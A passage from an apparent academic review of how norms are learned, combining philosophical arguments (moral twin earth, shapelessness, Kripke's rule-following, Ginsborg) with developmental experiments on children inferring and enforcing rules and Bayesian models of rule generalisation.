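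A learner who could sort people exactly as the islanders do would therefore have learned their standards, but she might not know that they were praising anyone. She could work this out from other behaviour, since people imitate those they call good, choose them as friends and hold them up to their children as examples. Hare's example therefore shows only that she needs facts beyond the labels.

Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, developed a similar thought into an argument against some forms of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. They were responding to Richard Boyd, who thought that "good" gets its reference in much the same way as "water". Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet just like Earth except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its lakes and taps. Most philosophers agree that "water" there refers to XYZ, because XYZ is what shapes how people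 there use the word. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, sets out the moral version roughly as follows:

1. On the causal theory, "good" refers to whatever property regulates a community's use of the word.
2. On Earth, let us suppose, that property is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth it is conforming to a principle that one could will as a universal law.
3. People on both planets use "good" to guide their choices and to praise and blame.
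4. The theory implies that the two words refer to different properties. If an Earthling calls it good to kill one innocent person to save many, and her twin calls it not good, they are not contradicting each other.
5. But they clearly seem to be, so the theory is wrong about "good".

Väyrynen replies that Boyd's theory has a further condition, that "good" refers to a property only if people's causal contact with it tends to make what they say about it more accurate over time. If the two planets' views would eventually converge, then both were probably talking about the same property all along and had different theories of it. If their views would never converge, even without bias, then the planets must differ in how they use the word, in how accurate their beliefs were to begin with, or in how reliably they reason, and it is no longer so clear that they mean the same thing.

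This may save Boyd's theory, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to learn what "good" refers to by studying how people use the word today. Even on that theory, current usage could be badly wrong, so the learner would need to know where further reasoning would lead.

Other defenders of realism question whether the two planets disagree about morality. Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, avoids that dispute by imagining only one person. You wake up in an alien hospital after a crash, and a nurse asks whether it is right to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. You say it is wrong, and she tells you that you come from a planet where happiness regulates moral words and everyone would push him, and that the crash has probably scrambled your moral judgement. Sinhababu thinks this does not settle that pushing him is right. By contrast, if you had said that water was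 H2O and then learned that XYZ regulated the word on your planet, you would change your mind.

Learning that you had a brain injury should presumably make you less sure of your answer, even if it doesn't settle it. Sinhababu suggests a version with a more awful morality for people who find the consequentialist planet attractive. If you learned that you came from a planet where "right" applied to killing strangers, you would hardly conclude that killing strangers was right, even after a crash.

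Ordinary norms are different, however. Suppose the newcomer hits her head and forgets which of two firms she works for. One forbids outdoor shoes and the other allows them. Once a doctor tells her which firm it is, she knows whether she may wear outdoor shoes at work. In this respect, "not allowed here" is like "water" and unlike "wrong". In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), David Merli suggests a similar division within morality, in which moral judgements could describe natural facts while the last "ought" before someone acts expresses an attitude. A learner might then classify acts as right or wrong and still have to decide what to do.

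### Can a concept without a pattern be learned?

Even if facts alone never entail a verdict, the acts that people call cruel might have something in common that an outsider could spot. John McDowell argued in 1981 that they might not:

1. If cruel acts shared a pattern that someone could describe in neutral terms, an outsider could learn to pick them out without understanding why anyone minds cruelty.
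2. There is no reason to think that he always could. Mocking a stammer, hiding a letter and praising somebody's rival can all be cruel, though they look nothing alike.
3. So all that cruel acts have in common may be that they are cruel.

Tsu (2012) calls this the shapeless thesis in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. It is compatible with the common view that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. That view guarantees that a function from complete descriptions of acts to verdicts exists, but the function might be just a gigantic list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that both sides of the debate agree that such a list would not count as a moral principle, partly because it would explain nothing.

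Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, objected that nobody could learn a concept like this:

1. People learn moral words from a finite number of examples.
2. They then apply the words to new cases, and largely agree.
3. If the examples had nothing descriptive in common, they would give no guidance about new cases.
4. So they must have something descriptive in common.

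A simple example shows why this objection is strong. If 20 yes-or-no features describe an act, there are 1,048,576 possible descriptions. Someone who has memorised the verdicts on 1,000 of them and expects no pattern knows nothing about the verdicts on the other 1,047,576.

The pattern need not be simple. In Jackson, Pettit and Smith's example, we judge an act wrong because it breaks a promise, then right because breaking the promise saved a life, and then wrong again because many more people died as a result. Each change of mind follows new descriptive information. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can also accept much of what moral particularists say about reasons. Particularists deny that moral thought depends on principles, and many argue that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example: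 when a law intrudes on private life, the fact that an act is illegal can be a reason to do it in protest. Classification can handle such cases without great difficulty, since a classifier can learn that the effect of one feature depends on others.

Particularists have two answers to the argument from learning. One, given in *Moral Particularism*, is that an experienced judge knows a range of ways in which a feature can matter, much as a competent speaker knows many uses of "and". The word has no core meaning common to "Two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?", yet speakers cope with new uses. But the same problem seems to arise for "and", because speakers also learned it from a finite number of sentences.

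A better answer, closer to McDowell's, is that learners' existing reactions shape what they take from the examples. A child who already minds being mocked or left out will find some acts alike that look unrelated to an outsider. Her reactions rule out most of the ways she could extend the examples to new cases, so the examples can guide her even if they share no pattern that can be stated in neutral terms. In learning theory terms, she has a helpful inductive bias. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that the acts do share a descriptive feature, since they all strike people with such reactions as cruel. McDowell could accept this and point out that an outsider would have to learn a lot about people before he could use that feature. The two sides are then fairly close, and much of what remains is an empirical question about how many examples an outsider would need.

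Shapelessness may not be special to morality. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that it is explained by general factors that aren't specific to evaluation. A pebble, a spoon and a bus ticket can all be souvenirs. Someone who didn't know why people keep mementos would struggle to find the pattern, but children still learn the word. If "cruel" is like "souvenir", McDowell could be right about cruelty without giving us much reason to separate learning norms from learning concepts.

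### Does sorting already involve an "ought"?

All these arguments take it for granted that sorting cats or souvenirs involves no "ought" of its own. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) puts this in doubt. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant another function, "quus":

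$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Your past answers fit both functions equally well. If you meant quus, you should now say 5. Alexander Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024), gives the core of the argument:

1. If you mean addition by "plus", some fact about your mental life, your dispositions or your social history makes this so.
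2. No such fact does.
3. So you don't mean addition by "plus".

Kripke rejected the obvious reply to the second premise, which is that you were disposed to say 125. He objected that a person's dispositions are finite, that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that the fact that you would say 125 doesn't show that you should. Learning theory has a similar difficulty. An inductive bias can explain why people settle on plus rather than quus, but it doesn't explain what makes 5 a mistake. In a classification problem the labels define what counts as a mistake, but someone had to supply them, and the sceptic can ask what that person meant.

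In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg (2011) answers the sceptic with the example of a child who has learned to count by twos from listening to other people. The child gets to 40 and says "42". She can't explain why and may not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", but 42 seems to her to belong there, and she is puzzled when someone suggests 43. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity, a sense that a response is appropriate which doesn't depend on first recognising a rule.

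Ginsborg thinks the same thing happens when a child sorts objects by colour. A trained parrot could say "green" to the same objects, and similar natural tendencies might explain what both do. But the child also regards the green spoon as *belonging* with the other green things. On her account, you mean addition if you are disposed to give the sum and to regard each answer as fitting your earlier ones. If you forget to carry and say 115, you have made a mistake because you were not disposed to regard that answer as appropriate.

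If Ginsborg is right, grasping a concept already involves a simple kind of "ought", so people don't first learn to classify and then learn what they ought to do. The child and the parrot would also get the same score on any test that counted only sorting errors.

Ginsborg admits she can't rule out two simpler explanations. The child may just enjoy the prospect of an adult's approval, or she may grasp the rule without being able to say so. Miller adds that people remember little of how they have used "plus", no two people have used it on the same occasions, and everyone makes mistakes. A real child may well have counted "12, 14, 15, 16" on her way to 40. It is hard to say that 42 still fits and that 15 was a slip without appealing to the rule Ginsborg wanted to avoid.

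Ginsborg's "ought" also involves much less than the "ought" of a social norm. A child who thinks that 42 belongs after 40 need not think that another child who says 43 has made a mistake, let alone demand that he say 42. So her argument would make classification and norm learning harder to distinguish, but it would not show that a sense of what fits amounts to an obligation.

### Where the four views part

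The four views of norm learning disagree on four main points:

1. What behaviour is evidence of. If norms are learned like concepts, acts and the reactions to them serve as examples of what is allowed or forbidden. Sripada and Stich treat behaviour as a cue that sets a special system to work, while on the hidden-cause view it is the joint product of norms, desires and circumstances. Hume's argument implies that it shows at most what people do, want and judge, which is not yet what they ought to do.
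2. How rules extend to new cases. Nichols's learner favours the narrowest rule that fits, and Churchland's goes by similarity to a prototype. Mikhail thinks that innate principles guide the extension. An observer who infers hidden causes asks which norm would best explain what people did, whereas McDowell thinks that she may have to share or understand the concerns behind a concept.
3. Whether judging a violation is judging a fact. Nichols thinks that people judge an act wrong by categorising it as a violation, and the hidden-cause view also treats the existence of a norm as a fact. Sripada and Stich could accept this about recognising a violation, but not about the urge to punish that follows. Hume traced the judgement to a feeling. McDowell believed in moral facts, but not ones that everybody could see from a neutral standpoint.
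4. Whether knowing a norm includes being moved by it. Nichols and Sripada and Stich both build motivation into the way people represent or store norms. An observer who infers a norm as a hidden cause can remain indifferent to it. Hare held that nobody sincerely accepts that she ought to do something unless she also accepts the instruction to do it, so an indifferent observer would know only what other people think she ought to do.

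## Do children infer and enforce rules from what they see people do?

By about age three, many children object when someone does something differently from how they have seen it done, even when the difference doesn't affect them. Psychologists have used these objections to study whether children learn only what people usually do or also what people should do.

A child may react to an unusual act because she thinks it is wrong or because it surprised her, and these are hard to tell apart. An experiment therefore needs an act that breaks a rule in one condition but not in the other.

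### A puppet that plays the game wrongly

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, created such cases with simple games. In their first study, 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centres learned games such as "daxing" (here a game, not an offence). An adult made a bat from two pieces of wood, used it to push a block across a board into a gutter, and said that this was daxing. She also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. After the child's turn, a puppet named Max arrived, said he was going to dax, and tipped the board.

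In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as equally good, and before tipping the board, Max said only that he was going to show the child something. If children objected only because they liked the bat better, they should have objected in both conditions.

The coders separated protests in normative language, such as "No! It does not go like this!", from commands such as "Take the stick!", which might only express what the child wanted. Three-year-olds used normative language in a little under half of the tasks in which Max made a mistake, and rarely in the control tasks. Two-year-olds used it less, but when Rakoczy and colleagues also counted commands, both ages objected more to the mistake than they did in the control tasks. Children who had corrected Max more readily during the warm-up protested more in the test, so some of those who kept quiet may also have noticed the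 mistake.

In a second study, 24 new three-year-olds learned a game in which a red and blue block served as a die, and players could put a block through a hole in a wall only when the die showed blue. Max then always used the blocks to build, and only his announcement beforehand differed. The children often objected if he had said that he was going to dax too, but hardly ever if he had said that he would rather build. Another 24 two-year-olds showed a weaker version of this pattern with an easier game. *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) varied the location instead of the announcement. An object had its ordinary use in one spot and a special use in another, where the game was played, and three-year-olds objected to the ordinary use only in the game's spot.

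So three-year-olds can understand that a rule applies only in a certain game, or even only in part of a room. But the children were applying rules they had been given more than inferring them from behaviour, because an adult had introduced and demonstrated the games.

### Rules that nobody taught

*Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) tested whether three-year-olds would infer a rule without being taught or told it. An adult performed a new action without saying that it was the right one. In some conditions she behaved like a teacher, for instance by calling the child by name. She also acted either as if she already knew the action ("I will do that now, yes") or as if she were making it up ("Huh, what's that?"). When a puppet later did something else, children protested more if the adult had seemed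 to know the action. Whether she had behaved like a teacher made no difference.

Schmidt and other colleagues went further in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016). As Schmidt and Rakoczy describe it, three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a trash bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The children copied the action, and protested when someone else later used the junk differently. They didn't infer a rule if the stranger had marked the action as an accident. Schmidt and his colleagues call such children "promiscuous normativists" because they infer norms so freely. In effect, the children take the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume complained about after seeing a single action.

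One action should tell a child surprisingly little about whether a rule exists. Suppose there are ten things to do with the shell and the wood. If a rule requires one of them, the child doesn't know in advance which it is, but the stranger will do it with probability 0.8 and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. The probability that the stranger pushes the shell is then

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.2}{9} = 0.1.$$

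If there is no rule, the stranger picks at random from all ten, and the probability of pushing the shell is also 0.1. The child has learned what the rule would probably be if there were one, but she should be no more confident that there is one. Two strangers independently pushing the shell would be evidence of a rule, since that is about 6.4 times as likely with a rule as without. On these assumptions, a child who infers a rule from a single action must have expected one before she saw the action.

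Such an expectation would explain why it mattered in the 2011 experiment whether the adult seemed to know the action. Already knowing the action suggests that there is an established way of doing things, while making it up suggests that there isn't. If people hardly ever did such odd things without a convention, the oddness itself would be evidence of one, but adults also fiddle with rubbish for no reason.

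Children even enforce rules they could not have inferred from anyone. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds to come up with a way to play with a toy while some puppets were present. A new puppet then played with it the "wrong" way. The children protested at similar rates whether they had invented their way of playing with others, invented it alone and then played together, or invented it and played alone. They also protested at similar rates whether they had been told to create a game with rules or just to come up with a way to play. Another 64 children, aged three, protested too, but less often.

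This makes protest a little harder to interpret. A child who invented a game by herself has no evidence of what her community requires, so when she protests, she may think that any settled way of doing something binds everyone, or she may just want others to play her way. In another experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, five-year-olds worked out together how to get rewards from an apparatus. Minutes after making this rule, they taught it to newcomers as if they had discovered it, using phrases like "One should do it this way!"

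### From what a group does to what its members should do

Most norms belong to groups, so a learner can usually observe more than one person's behaviour. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be* (2017), Roberts, Gelman and Ho introduced children aged 4 to 13 and adults to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways such as which berries they ate. Participants then judged individuals, including a Hibble who ate the berries that Glerks usually ate. Children disapproved of him, but older children disapproved less. Adults did not share these judgements, according to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports the same tendency, with some differences, among children in mainland China.

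The decline with age could mean that people gradually learn that many common behaviours are only habits. They may also learn that it sounds intolerant to criticise someone's choice of berries. Adults don't lose the tendency altogether. Tworek and Cimpian ran five studies with 629 children and adults, and traced the step from "is" to "ought" partly to the way people explain regularities. Someone asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day may think of the beauty of roses and overlook history or marketing. If people give roses because they are beautiful, it seems to follow that giving them is good.

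Children may not even need a social group to draw this inference. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, 747 participants, children aged four to nine and adults, judged members of invented animal kinds and invented social groups. The children said it was wrong for an individual to behave unlike the rest of its kind or group. If they mean the same thing by "wrong" in both cases, they may mean something like "not how a proper member of its kind behaves", which is closer to Ginsborg's sense of what fits than to an obligation. That would make norm learning and concept learning more alike, but the similarity would come from a simple "should" in children's concepts of animals.

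A group's habits can also change what children do without changing what they think is right. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) showed 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area a slideshow about an invented "Neighborhood X". Some saw people there doing good things, such as cleaning up graffiti, while others saw people doing bad things, such as spray-painting it. The children then said how many people in the neighbourhood would recycle, litter, or keep a package meant for someone else. The two groups gave very different answers, even about behaviour that neither slideshow had shown.

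The children also played a game in which they could share with a child from Neighborhood X. Those who expected better behaviour there gave more, although the slideshow hadn't shown anyone giving. When the experimenters later asked for help with a task, the children's willingness depended on what they thought of their own neighbourhoods. They had evidently learned a local pattern and extended it to new acts, but not to other places. But the experimenters had only asked what people in the neighbourhood *would* do. A child might share less in a rough neighbourhood without thinking that she ought to.

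### Copying steps that do nothing

Children might copy pointless actions because they expect most of what adults do to follow a rule. In over-imitation, a learner copies parts of a demonstration that do nothing to reach its goal. Researchers first observed it in three- and four-year-olds who watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. Adults over-imitate too, but chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans leave out any step they recognise as irrelevant, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021).

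Children might copy the extra step because they mistakenly believe that it helps to produce the result. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) describe two other explanations. Children might copy the step to feel closer to the person who showed it to them, or they might think of it as part of how the activity is done, just as people clink glasses before drinking without thinking that it helps them drink.

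Children seem to distinguish conventions from techniques. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) describes how children adjust their copying to whether they are learning a practical skill or a convention, and Schmidt and Rakoczy report that they leave out the unnecessary step when the aim is efficiency. Children also protest when someone else reaches the goal without that step. Causal confusion doesn't easily explain these protests, because the children have just seen that the step wasn't needed. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) also concluded that norms explained their results better than either causal confusion or the wish to feel close to someone.

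Other findings fit this explanation less well. Ben Kenward found that children aged three to five objected more to a puppet that tried to polish jewels with a black marker than to one that skipped an unnecessary knock on the jewel. So if children think the knock is required, they seem to care less about it than about common sense. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high levels of over-imitation among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, regardless of social interaction. It interprets this as support for causal explanations or for a habit of copying everything. A defender of the norm explanation could reply that people follow conventions in private too, as Gächter and colleagues found with arbitrary rules.

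More than one process may lead children to over-imitate, or copy unnecessary steps. In *Evidence for a dual-process account*, children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally, but came to prefer the kind ones once they knew that the task had several solutions. Over-imitation is therefore only weak evidence that a child has inferred a norm, unless the child also objects when others leave out the unnecessary step.

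### Enforcement in other societies

Many of these experiments tested children in Western cities, who might be unusually ready to correct people. *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. The children learned rules for a new sorting game, and some then watched another child play. Across societies, the observers intervened more often when the player broke the rule the observers had learned than when the player followed it. These interventions also seemed to work, since they predicted whether the player adopted the observer's rule.

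Societies differed in how much children intervened and in whether they used words, gestures or actions. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that rural children protested as much as urban children, or more. The researchers had expected less direct correction in small rural communities, where everyone knows everyone and people can rely on reputation instead. The children were also correcting other children, which is more natural than correcting a puppet. However, the experimenters had taught them the rules, so the study is better evidence that children in many places enforce norms than that they infer them.

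*The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) studied norms that communities already had, in two villages in the Republic of the Congo that BaYaka foragers share with Bandongo fisher-farmers. Each people has its own sharing norms, and other norms govern sharing between them. Children aged 5 to 17 and adults played a game in which they could share with someone from their own people or from the other. Children acquired the norms for sharing both within and between the two peoples in middle childhood. Lew-Levy and colleagues had expected children to match adults' choices earlier when sharing with their own people, because members of the two peoples trade with each other mostly from adolescence onward.

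In interviews with 66 adults, the Bandongo mostly said they had learned to share through instruction, whereas the BaYaka mostly said they had learned by watching and imitating. These childhood memories may be unreliable, but they fit with how the BaYaka enforce sharing. The BaYaka seldom single out an offender. Instead, they blame poor sharing for a failed hunt, condemn selfishness in general terms in public speeches, or act out selfish behaviour as satire. A BaYaka child therefore has to work out whose behaviour a speech is about and what was wrong with it. She has less direct evidence than a child whose parent says "don't!", and an experiment that counted only direct protests would miss much of the enforcement around her.

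### What protest measures

Schmidt and Rakoczy prefer measuring protest to measuring infants' attention, because longer looking shows only that something was unexpected. They argue that measures of attention cannot, even in principle, distinguish an expectation that people *will* do something from an expectation that they *should*.

Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, showed 11-month-olds cartoons in which one character knocked two balls together and a second did the same and was welcomed. A third character then either knocked the balls together or threw them in the air, and the first two either welcomed the newcomer or turned away angrily. The infants' pupils widened more when the pair rejected a character who had conformed or welcomed one who hadn't. The infants didn't look longer in these cases, though Köster and Hepach had predicted that they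 would.

Infants may therefore connect conformity with approval before they can talk. But each cartoon had already shown a character winning approval by copying another, so the infants could have learned this like any other regularity. Köster and Hepach acknowledge that the infants' understanding could be descriptive, though they favour interpreting it as an early, implicit grasp of norms. The infants seem to have, at most, the simple concept an empiricist might start from, "gets people told off".

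Protest is better evidence, because a child who says "You have to do it like this!" is trying to change what someone does. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) argues that it is still ambiguous. A child who sees Max tip the board might think he is disobeying the adult, can't manage the bat and needs help, or isn't doing what he said he would do. None of these interpretations applies in the original control condition. In a study the paper cites, a puppet couldn't play correctly because its hands were tied. Children offered more help but used just as much normative language, so children who use such language aren't always accusing someone of breaking a rule.

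Brandl and colleagues tested the third possibility with 37 children aged three to five. A toy father told his children that they must cross the road only at a green light. One of the toy children then said she was going to cross, and crossed at a red light. Nearly all the participants knew the rule, but only five said anything, and only one of them used normative language. In another condition, the toy child said she would cross the road but crossed the yard instead, which broke no rule. About four in ten participants commented, and six of them used normative language.

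When Brandl and colleagues acted out the daxing game with miniature figures for 32 children of similar ages, 47% protested in normative language. Shyness or unwillingness to interrupt a story therefore does not fully explain the other children's silence. The gap between what Max says and what he does may account for much of the protest in the original experiments, but it can't account for all of it. Children also protested in the experiments on places and on untaught actions, where the puppet did not contradict its own announcement.

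A study described by Schmidt and Rakoczy suggests that children notice more than a mismatch between words and actions. A speaker either commented on what an actor was doing or told the actor what to do, and the actor's behavior didn't match the words. Three-year-olds corrected the speaker when the words were a comment, and the actor when they were an order. The mismatch was the same in both cases, so an account based on surprise would need something extra to explain whom the children corrected. The comment is like the list Anscombe's detective makes of what a shopper buys, and the order is like the shopper's own shopping list.

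These children had certainly grasped direction of fit, but an order from one person isn't yet a norm. Brinck criticizes the game experiments on similar grounds in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*. She argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, and that the norms that guide children's natural play are more fluid and open to negotiation. Three-year-olds also object when a puppet tears up another puppet's drawing, and they object less when it tears up a blank sheet. None of Brandl and colleagues' rival explanations applies there, but the damage could upset a child who isn't thinking of a rule.

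Heyes's criticism that researchers don't test the rival theories against each other applies here too, because ordinary learning can explain much of the protest. The word "daxing", or the place where the game is played, could lead a child to expect one action, and she might complain when she sees another. The control conditions rule out a general dislike of the action, but not an expectation that depends on context.

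Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023), in *Don't Neglect the Middle Ground, Inspector Gadget!*, defend a position between Heyes's theory and an innate norm system. Their best evidence may be the research on agreement. In one experiment, three-year-olds enforced a new game rule if every player had agreed to it, but not if anyone had dissented, even when 90% had agreed. A child who tracked only how common agreement was should have been nearly as confident in the rule at 90% as at 100%.

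Heyes could answer that once a player has openly refused a rule, nobody should be surprised when someone ignores it. A cleaner test would set habit against agreement. Suppose a group has always pushed the block with a bat, and everyone now agrees to tip the board instead. If a player then picks up the bat, a child should object if she goes by what "we" have agreed, but not if she goes by what is usual. Schmidt and Rakoczy think researchers from rival camps should choose such tests together and agree beforehand on what the results would mean.

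### How far concept learning would get a child

A child who learned only what counts as daxing, and no rule about how people ought to act, would still do quite well on the daxing task. The adult has shown her one action that counts as daxing and one that doesn't, so when Max announces that he will dax and tips the board, she can say "That's not daxing!" In the control condition nobody uses the word, so she would have nothing to correct. Children as young as 16 months correct adults who misname familiar objects.

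But she would have no reason to say "You have to use the bat!", which corrects what Max did rather than what he called it. "It does not go like this!" could correct either, and the coders counted it as normative. It would help to know how many children told Max to change his action and how many only denied that it was daxing.

She would do worse with the snail shell. The stranger didn't name anything, so no one could misapply a word. Even if she made up a category for what the stranger did, one example would give her no reason to object to other uses of the shell, just as seeing a dog would give her no reason to think something was wrong with cats.

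The concept-learning view can still explain the children's protest if children can learn what rules are usually like, as Ayars and Nichols suggest. By the age of three, a child has heard many corrections and may have concluded that there is a right way to do most things adults do on purpose. Promiscuous normativity would then be an overhypothesis. This would fit the moderate claim well, because children would be using ordinary inference but with expectations they don't have when they sort animals. The experiments don't show that children learned these expectations, which could also be innate or come from doing things with others. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the snail-shell experiment in a place where adults rarely correct individual children. If the expectation comes from correction, children there should object less to what people do with the shell.

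## How people extend a rule to new people, new acts and exceptions

A child who is sure there is a right way to push the snail shell doesn't yet know when the rule applies. It might apply to her but not her cousins, or to shells but not pine cones, and there might be an exception when somebody needs the wood to prop open a door. She could decide by treating each new case like the known cases it most resembles, much as Churchland's network recognises faces. Psychologists can test whether people do this by keeping the resemblance between cases fixed and changing something else.

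### New people

Many rules bind only some people. For example, only cashiers may take money out of the till. To study how people infer whom a rule covers, Partington and colleagues invented an island with about 100 inhabitants, all of them Hibbles or Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. In the study, 480 adults watched a video that picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group, say the Hibbles, and labelled each as breaking a rule. They then judged whether others, including a Glerk with a ribbon, were breaking it too.

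What varied was how many of the islanders were Hibbles. If most of them are, it is no surprise that all four offenders were Hibbles, even if the rule applies to everyone. If only one islander in five is a Hibble, four Hibbles in a row would be quite a coincidence under a rule for everyone. By the size principle, a learner who starts out undecided between the two rules and sees $n$ violations in a group that makes up a share $q$ of the population should give the rule for everyone a probability of

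$$P(\text{everyone} \mid D) = \frac{q^{n}}{1 + q^{n}}.$$

The table compares this with how often people applied the rule to the other group. The 120 children, aged five to eight, saw only two of the versions.

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Undecided learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | |

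A Glerk with a ribbon looks just as much like the four offenders whether Hibbles are rare or common, so resemblance alone can't explain why the adults' answers changed. Resemblance could explain the change if learners gave rare features more weight, because being a Hibble would then matter more when there were few Hibbles. But those learners would already be using the statistics in the formula, so there would be little difference between the two accounts.

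The adults also applied the rule to outsiders much more readily than the formula predicts. They may have had to start out favouring a rule for everyone. The narrow rule always fits the examples at least as well as the broad one, so a learner who began undecided could never come to favour the broad rule after seeing offenders from only one group. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to expect norms to apply broadly unless told otherwise, which would be another overhypothesis.

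But a strong expectation doesn't fully explain the numbers. To end up at 28% in the first version, the learner would have to start 99.6% sure that the rule was for everyone, but to end up at 48% in the third, she would have to start only 69% sure. The fit is much better if she starts 60% sure and counts the four violations as one, which gives predictions of 23%, 43%, 55% and 60%. Perhaps people suspected that whoever made the video had chosen the offenders, so that seeing four told them little more than seeing one. Some participants may also have followed the statistics closely while others assumed from the start that rules are for everyone.

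The children's average combines two age groups that responded differently. In the trials that Partington and colleagues could score, seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone, including a purple visitor called a Zorg, 24% of the time when the offenders came from a small minority and 55% of the time when they came from the majority. Five- and six-year-olds did so about 60% of the time in both cases. Some of the younger children could put the rule into words, and the rules they stated did differ between the two cases, so they may have noticed the statistics without using them to judge individuals.

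Children can use such statistics at a much younger age to learn what someone likes. Three- and four-year-olds who see a person take blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles conclude that the person likes blue flowers. Partington and colleagues think norms may differ from preferences here, because children regard a preference as one person's own but readily extend conventions, norms and the names of things to other people. Norms resemble words in this respect, as one would expect on the concept-learning view.

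Other researchers have concluded from experiments with invented groups that children have a tribal bias: they automatically take a group's habits to bind only its members. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021), in *Is children's norm learning rational?*, reanalysed 40 such findings, from 1,369 children aged 4 to 13. They objected that the original studies had compared children's choices with chance. A child who has heard only about Hibbles, an invented group, has good reason to favour a rule for Hibbles, so she can choose it more than half the time without being biased. Compared with what a rational learner would infer from the same evidence, the children showed no bias towards narrow rules and perhaps a slight one towards rules for everyone. The size of any such bias depends on how much weight a rational learner should give to a few examples. If four examples should count as only one, children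 and adults are both less inclusive than they appear.

People also think that some rules hold everywhere, whatever the locals believe. Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use agreement as evidence that a rule is universal. A toy calculation shows why that can be sensible. Suppose a moral question has one right answer, and each of ten people independently finds it with probability 0.8. At least nine of them will then agree about 38% of the time. If the answer varies from culture to culture, so that each person is equally likely to hold either view, at least nine will agree only 2% of the time, but a six-to-four split is over four times as likely as when there is one right answer. Similarity doesn't help people judge whether a rule is universal, because the act it forbids looks the same either way.

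Ayars and Nichols also found that people who reject universal truth on a moral question tend towards a moderate relativism, and still regard very unusual positions as mistaken.

Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, object that agreement is good evidence only if people largely formed their views independently. Suppose someone hears that most people agree, infers that there must be one right answer, and adopts the majority's view to be consistent. The next person will then see more agreement, although no one has added any evidence. The paper explores this problem with computer simulations. It seems particularly serious for norms, since British drivers agree about which side to drive on because other British drivers do. A Bayesian learner could discount agreement that comes from copying, but only if she knew who had copied whom.

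### Acts that no rule mentions

No set of rules covers every act, so people need a default for the acts it leaves out. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) describes two such defaults, called closure principles. Natural liberty permits whatever the rules don't forbid, and residual prohibition forbids whatever they don't permit. A child told "You can't play in the living room" may conclude that she can play anywhere else in the house, whereas a child told "You can play in the living room" may conclude that she has to stay there.

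Stegall and colleagues tested adults with a story about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn. The farm's mice must follow a book that contains only two rules. Forty participants read that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and another 40 read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 1.93 after two permissions and 5.74 after two prohibitions.

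A classifier that relied on similarity would get this backwards. After seeing two barns labelled "permitted", it would label a third barn "permitted", and after seeing two labelled "forbidden", it would label the third "forbidden". Relying on similarity is often sensible. Someone who falls ill after eating two kinds of red mushroom should probably avoid a third. But nobody chose those mushrooms to teach him which kinds are dangerous, whereas an older mouse who teaches the rules has chosen what to mention.

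Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, predicted the reversal from the assumption that the teacher knows the rules and chooses informative examples. Even a teacher who picked her examples at random would produce some of the effect. Suppose that mice may visit either all four barns or only the red and yellow ones, and that the learner thinks these equally likely. If all four are open, there are six pairs of barns the teacher could name, so she names red and yellow with probability $1/6$. If only those two are open, she has to name them. The learner should therefore conclude that

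$$P(\text{only red and yellow are open} \mid \text{she names them}) = \frac{1}{1 + 1/6} \approx 0.86.$$

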